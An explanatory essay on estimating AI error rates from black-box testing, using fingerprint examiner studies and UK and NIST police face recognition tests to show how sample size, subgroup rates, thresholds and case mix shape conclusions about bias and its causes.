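# Measuring how often AI systems fail without knowing why, and what it means for testing

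## What an error rate measures and why no explanation is needed

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. The fitted model may contain billions of numbers, called weights, and its builders often cannot say why it gives one output rather than another. They can still measure how often it is wrong by giving it a set of inputs, comparing its outputs with the correct answers, and counting the errors. The resulting error rate is the share of cases from a stated population for which the system's output counts as wrong.

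Many audits rely on such counts. An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone who has to report on it, often an outsider. Companies that regard their models as trade secrets seldom let outsiders see much. The usual minimum is black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car and access to the weights to inspecting every component, though it uses "white-box" more broadly to include access to the training procedure and source code. Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need, but black-box access and a list of correct answers are enough to measure an error rate. It is harder to establish what an auditor can conclude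 from that rate without an explanation of the errors.

### How many cases a test needs

Write p for the true error rate over the test population, which is the set of cases from which the tester draws a sample. Score each sampled case 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score over the whole population is p, and the average over a sample of n cases, p̂, is the tester's estimate of it. An unlucky sample can put p̂ some way from p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how often that happens:

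P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the margin of error. Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of a misleading test that the tester will accept, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), the formula gives ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 cases. No term in the formula describes the system, so a spam filter with fifty weights and a language model with a trillion need the same number of cases.

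The proof requires no explanation of the system's failures, because it treats the system only as a source of zeros and ones. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) begin by taking the exponential of the summed scores and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean. Because the cases are independent, the mean of this exponential splits into a product of means, one for each case. A lemma then caps every factor, using only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) accordingly states the result for any classifier. The result requires the developer to fix the model before the tester draws the cases, as *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) spells out.

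Narrowing the margin of error increases the required sample far more than raising the confidence level does. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample, to about 73,800, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it only to about 26,500.

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every possible value of p, including values near one half, where samples vary most, so its margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 46 errors in 2,000 cases. The estimated error rate is 2.3%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about ±3 points. The ordinary textbook interval is narrower because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much samples vary. The standard error is √(0.023 × 0.977 / 2,000), or about 0.34 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.66 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 3.0%. The "95%" means that about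 95 in 100 such tests would produce an interval that contains the true rate.

That textbook interval doesn't work when the tester finds no errors, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The tester can instead calculate the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors. With 3,000 cases, that means solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p of about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without an error. To show from testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester therefore needs about three million cases without an error.

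### Examiners as black boxes

Forensic scientists have applied the same reasoning to people. A forensic black-box study measures how often examiners reach the right conclusion without considering how they reach it. It treats training, experience, equipment and procedure as a single system that turns inputs into outputs. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon man with no connection to the Madrid train bombings, over a fingerprint linked to the attack. This mistake led to the push for black-box testing, which an FBI committee recommended after reviewing the science of fingerprint comparison.

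In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair contained a latent print, the kind left on objects at a crime scene, and a clean print from a known person. The researchers knew which pairs matched. Among 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, examiners declared a match six times, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same source. Examiners rely on expertise, without a numerical standard for how much similarity is enough, and the researchers could measure these error rates without one.

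Courts used the figures almost at once. The judge in a case about the bombing of a San Diego federal courthouse cited the six errors in 4,083 when he admitted fingerprint evidence. An error rate can also lead a court to limit testimony. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), the court used an error rate of about one in 46 from a firearms study and allowed the examiner to testify only that the marks were consistent with the gun in question. Neither court needed an explanation of the errors to use the rate.

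### What the count takes for granted

Estimating an error rate from test cases relies on four assumptions: the cases are drawn independently from the population that matters, the system stays the same, there are correct answers to compare with, and the parties agree on what counts as a failure.

The proof relies mostly on independence, which is easy to lose. If you toss a coin once and copy the result a thousand times, the average is 0 or 1 rather than close to one half, and adding more copies does not help. Real test sets contain milder versions of this problem. The latent prints in the 2011 study came from only 21 people. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, point out that comparisons in such studies are almost never independent, because each examiner judges many items and many examiners judge each item.

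A small number of examiners can make most of the errors in a study. In the newest fingerprint study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) counts 11,394 of those responses as concerning prints that did not match. The false positive rate was 0.2%, and one participant made most of those errors. Without that participant, the rate would have been less than half as high. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* similarly reports that about 80% of its 173 examiners made no false positive or false negative errors on bullets, and that a small number made most of the errors.

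A pooled rate therefore describes the individual examiner who testifies rather poorly. Examiners in the 2011 study saw an average of 33 non-matching pairs each. By the rule of three, an examiner who made no false positive errors on 33 pairs could still have a false positive rate of up to about 9%. A test of a single machine-learning system avoids this problem because the same system answers every case, but some of the inputs may still be related, such as ten photographs of one face.

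The test cases must also come from the population that matters. The 2025 lecture notes give the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to read Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. An error rate measured on newspaper text would be valid for that text but of little use for Twitter. Testing on cases that the developer used to fit the model is even worse, because they are not new draws from any population. The same notes describe a program that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or even day. It can memorise the answers for the half of the students it has seen and make no errors on them, but it can only guess for the other half, so its true error rate is at least one quarter. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) makes the general point that Hoeffding's bound for a fixed classifier does not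 automatically hold when the same sample is used for both fitting and testing.

The condition that the system stays the same is hard to apply to people. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* cites several findings that individual examiners sometimes change their decisions. Software seems to meet the condition more easily. Even a system that picks its outputs partly at random has a well-defined error rate, provided the random procedure does not change. But a vendor who retrains the model has made a new system, and the old count does not carry over to it. The results of a black-box audit hold only for the version and settings that the auditor tested, on inputs like those the auditor sent, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that such results "are guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

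The fingerprint researchers knew the correct answers because they had collected the prints under controlled conditions. In other settings, correct answers can be impossible to get. When a lending program turns down an applicant, nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake, because the applicant never has the chance to repay the loan.

The definition of failure can change the result more than anything else on the list. In forensic tests, examiners may answer "inconclusive" or judge a print to be of no value for comparison. Almost all forensic black-box studies count an inconclusive answer as correct. Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed a study of palm prints in which about 35% of the responses were either "inconclusive" or "no value". In 61% of the instances where one examiner answered "inconclusive", another reached a definite conclusion on the same item. After adjusting for missing answers,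 they found that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% with inconclusive answers still counted as correct, and over 28% with those answers counted as missing. Their models rely on assumptions about the missing answers, and they do not present the models as a solution. Even so, a seventyfold range from one set of responses is a reason to read the definition of failure before the error rate. The error rate of a system that outputs a score also depends on the threshold, the score above which the user treats the output as a positive decision.

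### How often, on which inputs, and why

Suppose two models each err on 5% of cases. Model A errs at about that rate in any group of people or documents the tester picks out. Model B errs on every member of one group, which makes up 5% of the cases, and never on anyone else. In a test of 2,000 cases, each model makes about 100 errors, and measuring the overall rate more precisely will not distinguish them.

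Sorting the errors by group shows the difference between the two models. About 100 of the 2,000 cases belong to the group. Model A gets around five of them wrong, and model B gets all 100 wrong. An error rate for one kind of case is a subgroup rate, and a statement that a system fails more often on some inputs than others is a failure pattern. Establishing a failure pattern takes inputs, outputs and answers, as before, plus a label giving each case's group. Testers tend to forget the label, and without it they will see 5% for both models. Tests of face recognition software by demographic group, for instance, need labelled photographs.

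Measuring error rates for subgroups also takes more cases. A tester who wants the one-point margin for a group that makes up 5% of the population needs 18,450 members of that group, and finding them by random sampling would take about 369,000 cases. Sampling the group directly is more efficient. Testing many groups at once requires more cases per group, because the more rates a tester computes, the more likely it is that one looks bad by chance. To keep the total risk at 5% across 20 groups, Hoeffding's bound requires about 33,400 cases in each.

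Besides sorting, testers can use paired queries to find causes that lie in the input, if a cause is anything that changes the error rate when it alone changes. They change one feature of an input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output flips. Social scientists have long tested human institutions this way. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names, so the names caused the difference.

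Such experiments seldom reveal why the system depends on that input. The résumé experiment does not show whether recruiters acted on dislike, habit or some guess about the applicant's background. For software, the reason is usually in the training data, the training target or the system's internals. Cen and Alur describe a formula used to rank posts in Facebook's News Feed that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider with test accounts could have counted angry posts and perhaps worked out which kinds of post rose in the feed, but the public learned of the fivefold weighting from a whistleblower in 2021.

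Knowing how a system came about is also not enough to determine its error rate. The same training data can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur stress, and these can differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else of interest. An auditor with all the training data but no access to the finished model would have no errors to count. Fingerprint research has similarly separated how often examiners err from how they decide. The 2011 study measured only their accuracy. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues took up the other question in 2020 in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*

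### When the mix of cases changes

Subgroup rates have a further use, which is to predict the error rate somewhere else. If w is a group's share of the cases in the new setting and r is its subgroup rate, then

new rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

with the sum running over all k groups. Move models A and B to a place where the vulnerable group makes up 30% of cases. Model A still errs on 5%. Model B errs on 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 0%, which is 30%. Nobody needs a new test to find this out, only a census of the new cases.

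The fingerprint figures show how a single error rate can mislead when the mix of cases changes. In the 2011 study, 59% of the comparisons behind the headline rates involved matching prints. With a false negative rate of 7.5% and a false positive rate of just under 0.15% (six in 4,083), about 4.5% of comparisons ended in a wrong conclusion, and 99.8% of declared matches were right. If a database search supplied the candidates and only 5% of pairs matched, the formula would give an overall error rate of about 0.5%, a ninth of the earlier figure. But on the study's figures, about 4 in every 100 declared matches would be wrong, up from 2 in 1,000, because false matches come from non-matching pairs, which would be much more common. The National Institute of Justice overlooks this when it explains the 0.1% rate as one error in every 1,000 declared matches. The rate is a share of comparisons between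 non-matching prints, so it doesn't give the share of declared matches that are wrong, which depends on the mix of pairs.

All of this assumes that the subgroup rates stay fixed, which they may not. Ulery and colleagues note that a database search turns up prints far more similar to the latent than other ways of finding candidates do, which may raise the risk of error. They took their non-matching pairs from such searches. The error rate for non-matching pairs therefore depends on how the pairs were found, and a laboratory that mainly compares prints from suspects detectives have already named would probably see fewer false matches than the study did.

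Their false positives also formed a pattern. The six errors involved five latent prints, four of which came from galvanized metal that technicians had treated with cyanoacrylate and light grey powder. Only 18% of the non-matching latents had that combination. The treatment often reversed the image, so that ridges appeared light where they would normally be dark, and the background was complex. Either feature, or something else about those prints, could have caused the errors, and six errors are little evidence. The researchers say they do not know whether other complex backgrounds or processing artefacts would raise the risk in the same way. A laboratory that lifts most of its prints from painted wood could therefore know exactly what share of its prints comes from each surface and still not know which error rate to apply to each share.

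## Police face recognition: measured differences and the search for their cause

Police use face recognition software to compare an image from a crime with a database of known people. Testers have run this software on millions of labelled photographs, so they know which groups of people it confuses most often. Explaining the differences has been harder, and the explanation newspapers favoured did poorly when researchers tested it.

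### From similarity scores to matches

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to calculate a similarity score. The user sets a threshold, and the program reports a match when the score is at or above it. A match between photographs of two different people is a false positive, and a failure to match two photographs of the same person is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

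A phone compares its user with one stored face, while a police search compares a photograph of an unknown person with every photograph in a database and gives the officer a list of candidates. The search fails if the list leaves out a person who is in the database, or if it contains anyone when the person is not. Some agencies set no similarity threshold and have the program return a fixed number of the closest faces every time. If that number is 50, every search for a person who is not in the database produces 50 wrong candidates, and a human reviewer has to reject them all.

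A false positive usually puts at risk someone whose photograph the police already hold. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of 26-year-old Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited.

Much of the public argument about errors in face recognition began with a study of a different task, labelling faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that do this and found that one mislabelled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues repeat these figures in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) and warn that the press seldom distinguished this task from recognition.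 Such a program classifies single photographs and never compares two faces, so police can't use its error rate to predict how often they will get a false match.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured face recognition itself. Its December 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs NIST had only the country of birth, so it limited its analysis of those photographs to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

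False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men with most algorithms. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. When comparing people of the same sex and country, one of the more accurate algorithms falsely matched about 1 in 22,000 pairs of Polish faces and about 1 in 420 pairs of Vietnamese faces.

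Those differences depend on using the same threshold for everyone, as nearly all operators do. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold until each group has the same false positive rate and then compare false negatives. Grother and colleagues object to this because it hides the largest differences and because no system used on travellers or suspects works that way.

False negative rates varied less, usually by factors below three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the photographs. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A police force that applied the failure pattern from one collection to the other would have been wrong about which group was at risk.

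To compare countries, the researchers compared each of about 442,000 photographs with each of about 441,500 others, which gave 195.2 billion comparisons of different people. Each photograph appeared in more than 440,000 comparisons, so the comparisons were far from independent, and the sample was effectively smaller than the total suggests. Still, sampling error does not explain a hundredfold difference that recurs across many separately built algorithms.

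The researchers also checked whether bad data could have produced their most extreme result, the very high false match rate for Somali faces with almost all algorithms. The figure for Somali men came from 1.7 million comparisons, so chance was an unlikely explanation. Clerks might have filed one man under two names, which would make correct matches count as false. But scores were also high between Somalis and Ethiopians, where that mistake is improbable. Most of the Somali women wore a headdress that left only the face exposed, but the men almost never wore one. The researchers discounted data errors as the cause and left the result unexplained.

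They also left the rest of the pattern unexplained. They list "analyze cause and effect" among the things they did not do, and they write that the reasons for the higher rates for African faces "are unknown". They had practical reasons for this. Developers had trained each algorithm separately, so each would have needed its own statistical model, and any software used to estimate skin tone from the photographs might have worked better on some groups than others. They advised anyone running a face recognition system to measure how its particular algorithm performs on the images it will actually process.

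### The system on the Police National Database

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of this kind for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the program that police forces use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The 401 subjects were actors, extras and police cadets, photographed in custody style, with smartphones and ordinary cameras, and in selfies. The laboratory placed their photographs among about 180,000 real custody images, which were split evenly between men and women from three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 "mated" searches, in which the database held another photograph of the subject, and 3,914 "non-mated" searches, in which it did not.

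With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, so accuracy could hardly differ between groups. Differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct: Asian | Correct: White | Correct: Black | False positive: Asian | False positive: White | False positive: Black | False positive: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
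| 0.90 | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The standard errors for the false positive rates at 0.80 were 1.1 percentage points for Asian subjects, 0.04 for White subjects, 1.5 for Black subjects and 2.6 for Black women. The standard errors for the correct identification rates at 0.90 were 0.6 points for Asian subjects, 1.0 for White subjects and 1.8 for Black subjects. Only 60 Black women took part, so the 95% interval for their false positive rate is wide, from about 5% to 15%.

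The laboratory estimated the overall false positive rate at 2.7%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. That is about twice the standard error expected from 3,914 independent searches, presumably because each subject supplied about ten photographs. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent searches.

For White subjects the standard error equals the rate, which is what a single false match would produce. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reported the test's most quoted result, that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, which matches the reported ratio. But White women accounted for roughly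 800 searches, so the 0.1% represents about one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. The ratio also falls to about 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. There is strong evidence of a large gap between White subjects and the others (p < 0.001), but the figure of 100 is unreliable.

The combined false positive rate for Black subjects hides a difference between men and women. At 0.80, the rate was 0.4% for Black men, 9.9% for Black women and 5.3% for Asian men. Skin colour alone would not easily explain these differences.

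### From the laboratory to the police database

The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey, which is about a hundred times as many as the laboratory's database. Each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. The laboratory saw this effect when it tested a different program, made by Corsight, for scanning live crowds. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the false positive rate was 0.002% with a list of 1,800 people and 0.017% with 18,000. If Cognitec's false positive rate grew in the same way, its 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19% on the full police database. Its rate may not grow this way, since Grother and colleagues found several algorithms whose rates hardly changed with database size. Until someone measures the rate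 on the full database, the zero in the top row of the table applies only to a database of about 180,000 images.

In a separate analysis of the candidate lists, the laboratory allowed for different mixes of people. It first gave all six groups (men and women of each ethnicity) equal weight, then weighted them to match either the census for England and Wales or police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, 34% of non-mated searches returned at least one candidate under equal weights. This fell to 15% with the census mix and 13% with the arrest mix, because White people make up most of both populations and have the lowest false positive rates.

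Reweighting also changed who came top of the candidate list. Black women made up 37% of the top candidates under equal weights, 15% with the census mix and 9% with the arrest mix. The share of White men rose from 4% to 16% and then 29%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the program's own bias does. That is a fair description of the totals, but Black women make up only 1% of the arrests, so at 9% of the top candidates they are still about nine times over-represented. White men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the top candidates.

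### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

Police chiefs had known for a year that the program was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Wilding and Boffey, they learned this in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. A higher threshold cuts false positives for everyone, so people could predict that the change would help without knowing why the program confused these faces.

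According to the council's own documents, the change significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. A 2026 police inspectorate report, as summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, gives a slightly different chronology, in which the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. Both the council and the Home Office refused to tell the reporters what the current setting was.

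The fall from 56% to 14% combines correct and false matches, so it doesn't show how many correct matches were lost. Suppose police searches went exactly as they did in the laboratory, and the higher threshold was 0.90. The program would find about 92% of the people who were in the database and return nobody else. If 14% of searches produced a match, then about 15% of the people the police were looking for were in the database. About 41 of the 42 percentage points of matches that disappeared would have been false.

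However, real crime footage is often much worse than the laboratory's photographs, and a correct match from a blurred image may also score low. If so, the forces were right that they had lost genuine leads. The inspectorate found that successful matches fell along with false ones. Counting how many of each the forces lost would require following up the matches, and inspectors found that forces often lacked the records to judge how effectively they used the technology. The council reversed the decision because the number of matches had fallen, without an error rate for either setting.

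A high threshold also affects groups unequally. Setting it at 0.90 removed the false positives, but the program then missed 13.1% of Black subjects, compared with 2.1% of Asian subjects. Being missed helps a guilty person but not the victims of the crime. On the laboratory's photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise because it kept 97.4% of correct identifications and produced few false positives in any group, although it may work less well on the real database because of that database's size.

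Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. Grother and colleagues advised against this for systems that check identity documents, because an impostor could choose a stolen passport from a group with a low threshold. The problem is more basic in a police search, because the officer doesn't know who the person is and would have to guess their ethnicity from the image before choosing a threshold.

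Human review is supposed to catch the errors that remain. The inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a potential match before acting on it. About a third of officers did not know or were unsure that a match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and because records are poor, the absence of reports is weak evidence that there were none.

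### A replacement with "no statistically significant bias"

The Home Office also bought another program. The government released the Cognitec results in December 2025, as part of what Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* called a "poorly-communicated information dump". The following week, Wilding and Boffey quoted a Home Office spokesperson as saying that the new program's algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office expected the program to become operational in 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, which identifies it as Idemia's MBSS, says the government now plans to make it available to forces in 2027. Police are meanwhile still using an algorithm they know to be more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities, as the campaign group Big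 Brother Watch stressed in its response to the inspectorate's report.

NIST's 2019 test gives some independent reason to expect an improvement. Idemia was among the developers whose database-search algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positives, and it had publicly described how it achieved this. However, NIST tested an earlier algorithm, so the new version needs its own test.

The government has described the new program as bias-free, which is a stronger claim than "no statistically significant bias". In the Cognitec results, at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and White women had no false positives, yet the National Physical Laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be statistically significant. With 60 Black women in the sample, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Under the laboratory's criteria,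 a system counts as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. A better criterion would set the largest difference that police could tolerate and require enough subjects to rule out anything bigger.

Two tests of the Corsight program, which Essex Police used to scan crowds, came to different conclusions in March 2026. The laboratory found that it recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, a difference that was not significant. Researchers at Cambridge ran an experiment with paid actors. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that they also found the system more likely to identify Black participants than people from other ethnic groups, but in their test the difference was significant.

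The results differed even more on overall accuracy. At the same threshold of 55, the laboratory measured 89% correct identifications and the Cambridge researchers 50.7%. Essex Police had earlier planned to treat all groups fairly by using a threshold of "0.6 or above", which came from the laboratory's test of a rival product by NEC. Each developer uses its own scale of scores, so the number had no meaning for Corsight's program. In August 2025 the force paused its use of the system, which an audit later attributed to possible problems with accuracy and bias.

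Black people were more likely to be recognised in Essex, but less likely than any other group with Cognitec's program at a threshold of 0.90. Together, these results rule out any general statement about which group face recognition "works worse for", and a theory of the cause would have to explain why the direction of the difference changes from one program to the next.

### Testing skin tone

A label such as "Black women" covers many factors that could affect a similarity score, including skin tone, face shape, hairstyle, makeup, lighting and the number of similar faces in the training data. To find a cause, researchers have to separate these factors. Teams at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame have spent several years trying to do so, and Pangelinan and colleagues review the results, including their own. Most of the experiments used ArcFace, a leading open-source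 program, and MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style photographs taken against a grey background.

Krishnapriya and colleagues began with skin tone, which journalists had widely treated as the cause of the differences. A BBC article, for example, said the technology is less accurate "the darker your skin tone". Comparing Black with White faces cannot test that claim, because the two groups differ in more than skin tone. The researchers therefore looked only at African American men.

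The researchers calculated similarity scores for pairs of different men and took two samples. The first came from the high-similarity tail, just above the score that only 1 pair in 10,000 exceeds, where a working system would make false matches. The second came from just above the median score, where no sensible threshold would produce a match. Three people independently rated the skin tone in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). If dark skin caused false matches, the tail sample should have contained more dark faces than the median sample.

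It did not. The ratings had nearly the same distribution in both samples, with V the most common, followed by IV, VI and III. The researchers got the same result with a second program, trained on different data.

Lighting could have hidden an effect, because an overexposed photograph makes skin look lighter than it is. In one man's 150 photographs, software mostly rated his skin between I and III. After the researchers corrected the colours using the grey background as a reference, most ratings were between III and V. They repeated the experiment with corrected images, six human raters and an automatic measure of skin tone, and again found little difference between the tail and the centre.

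This is good evidence against the simple claim that darker skin by itself drives false matches, but it has limits. Almost none of the men had ratings of I or II, so the experiment couldn't compare very light with very dark skin. It covered two research programs and no commercial ones. It also left out women, and in the British test Black women had a far higher false positive rate than Black men. Pangelinan and colleagues say only that they found no clear evidence that skin tone is the driving factor, and that the question needs more study.

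Cook and colleagues, however, tested eleven commercial systems and found that darker skin went with lower similarity scores between two photographs of the same person. Lower scores would lead to more false negatives, whereas the experiments on African American men concerned false positives, so the findings can both be true. The camera may explain part of the lower scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results updated in March 2025, lists underexposure of dark-skinned people as one way that poor photography raises their false negative rate. In that case, better lighting would help.

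Howard and colleagues also reported that among men under 40, African Americans had a higher false match rate than White men, but among men 40 and over, White men had the higher rate. The difference in skin tone between the two groups doesn't reverse at 40, so at least one other factor must affect the false match rate.

### Face shape, training data and hair

The Florida and Notre Dame groups studied the gap between men and women more thoroughly than the gap between races. In their data, women tended to have more false matches and more missed matches than men.

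Perhaps women's faces are physically harder to tell apart. Men's faces are larger on average and vary more in height. The researchers measured faces with a 3D scanner and tried to remove these differences one at a time:

- They divided each sex into wider and narrower faces, and both halves produced almost the same scores.
- They dropped the photographs of men with the longest and shortest faces until men's face height varied about as much as women's, and the gap in false matches stayed.
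- They paired 464 photographs of men with 464 photographs of women whose faces had nearly the same ratio of width to height. The gap stayed again.

None of the three measurements accounted for the gap, although a face has many other dimensions that these tests did not cover.

The next possible cause was training data, since many public collections contain more men than women. Albiero and colleagues trained new networks on equal numbers of men and women, but women's faces remained harder to distinguish. They then varied the proportion of men in the training data from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the number of people and images constant. This is close to an ideal test of a cause, because only the proportion of men changes.

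The mix of men and women in the training data affected the results, but equal numbers did not lead to equal accuracy. Training data with 75% women gave the smallest gap between the sexes but lowered accuracy for both. For African American faces, and for a second set of photographs from Notre Dame, average accuracy was highest with 75% men. The experiments varied only the proportion of men and women, so they do not show whether adding more African or Asian faces would reduce the differences between races.

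One of the error rates finally changed when Albiero and colleagues controlled for how much of the face was visible in each photograph. They used software to mark which pixels belonged to the face. The face filled 45% to 70% of the cropped image in most mugshots of men and 25% to 45% in most mugshots of women, partly because women's hairstyles more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces. The researchers masked the outer area of every photograph, then matched each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same parts of the face.

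When the researchers equalised how much of the face was visible in women's and men's photographs, women's false negative rate in the mugshots fell to the same level as men's or slightly below it. In a set of photographs of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. The program was unchanged and had been trained on data with far fewer women than men, so women's extra missed matches in the mugshots came largely from the test photographs. The researchers attribute the effect to hairstyle, makeup and face shape. The experiment equalised only the visible area, which depends on both hair and anatomy, so it can't separate their effects.

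Women's false positive rate stayed higher than men's. The researchers grouped faces by how close together ArcFace placed them, and women's faces merged into clusters sooner than men's. They conclude that women's faces are inherently more alike. But the distances came from ArcFace, so the clustering may only be the false positive result in another form. A different program, or one trained differently, might place the same women's faces further apart.

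The measured differences between groups were real, but at least twice they had suggested the wrong cause. The direct tests found no clear effect of dark skin, which had seemed to explain the higher false match rates for Black people. Much of the difference in false negative rates between women and men came from how much of the face the photographs showed, although it had seemed that developers had trained on too few women. A developer who acted on the obvious explanation could have spent a great deal on new training data without removing the difference.

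### Algorithms developed in China

The best evidence that training affects racial differences in error rates comes from NIST's 2019 test. Most algorithms had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers, including Megvii, Dahua, Hikvision and Yitu, did not. Their rates for East Asians were close to those other algorithms achieved only for Eastern Europeans.

This proves that high false positive rates for East Asians are avoidable. On its current web page, NIST attributes false positives primarily to the anatomical similarity of faces, but similarity can't be the only cause if some programs distinguish Vietnamese or Chinese faces about as well as Polish ones. An obvious explanation is that Chinese developers trained their programs on more Chinese faces. NIST also lists under-representation in the training data as a possible reason for differences in false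 positives.

The comparison doesn't establish that explanation, because the researchers knew where each company was based but very little about its training data. Yitu had said at a meeting in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, but Grother and colleagues did not know whether that was all of it. Chinese and foreign developers may also have differed in network design, training method or total amount of data. The researchers allow for this by attributing the result to training data "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development".

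Some of their results fit the training explanation badly. Algorithms from other Chinese developers, including SenseTime and Deepglint, had the usual high rates for East Asian faces. The few algorithms the researchers understood to come from India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. One of Yitu's algorithms had smaller differences for both East Asians and West Africans, although nothing suggests that Yitu had an unusual number of West African photographs. Greater overall accuracy could explain that last result just as well as the choice of training faces could.

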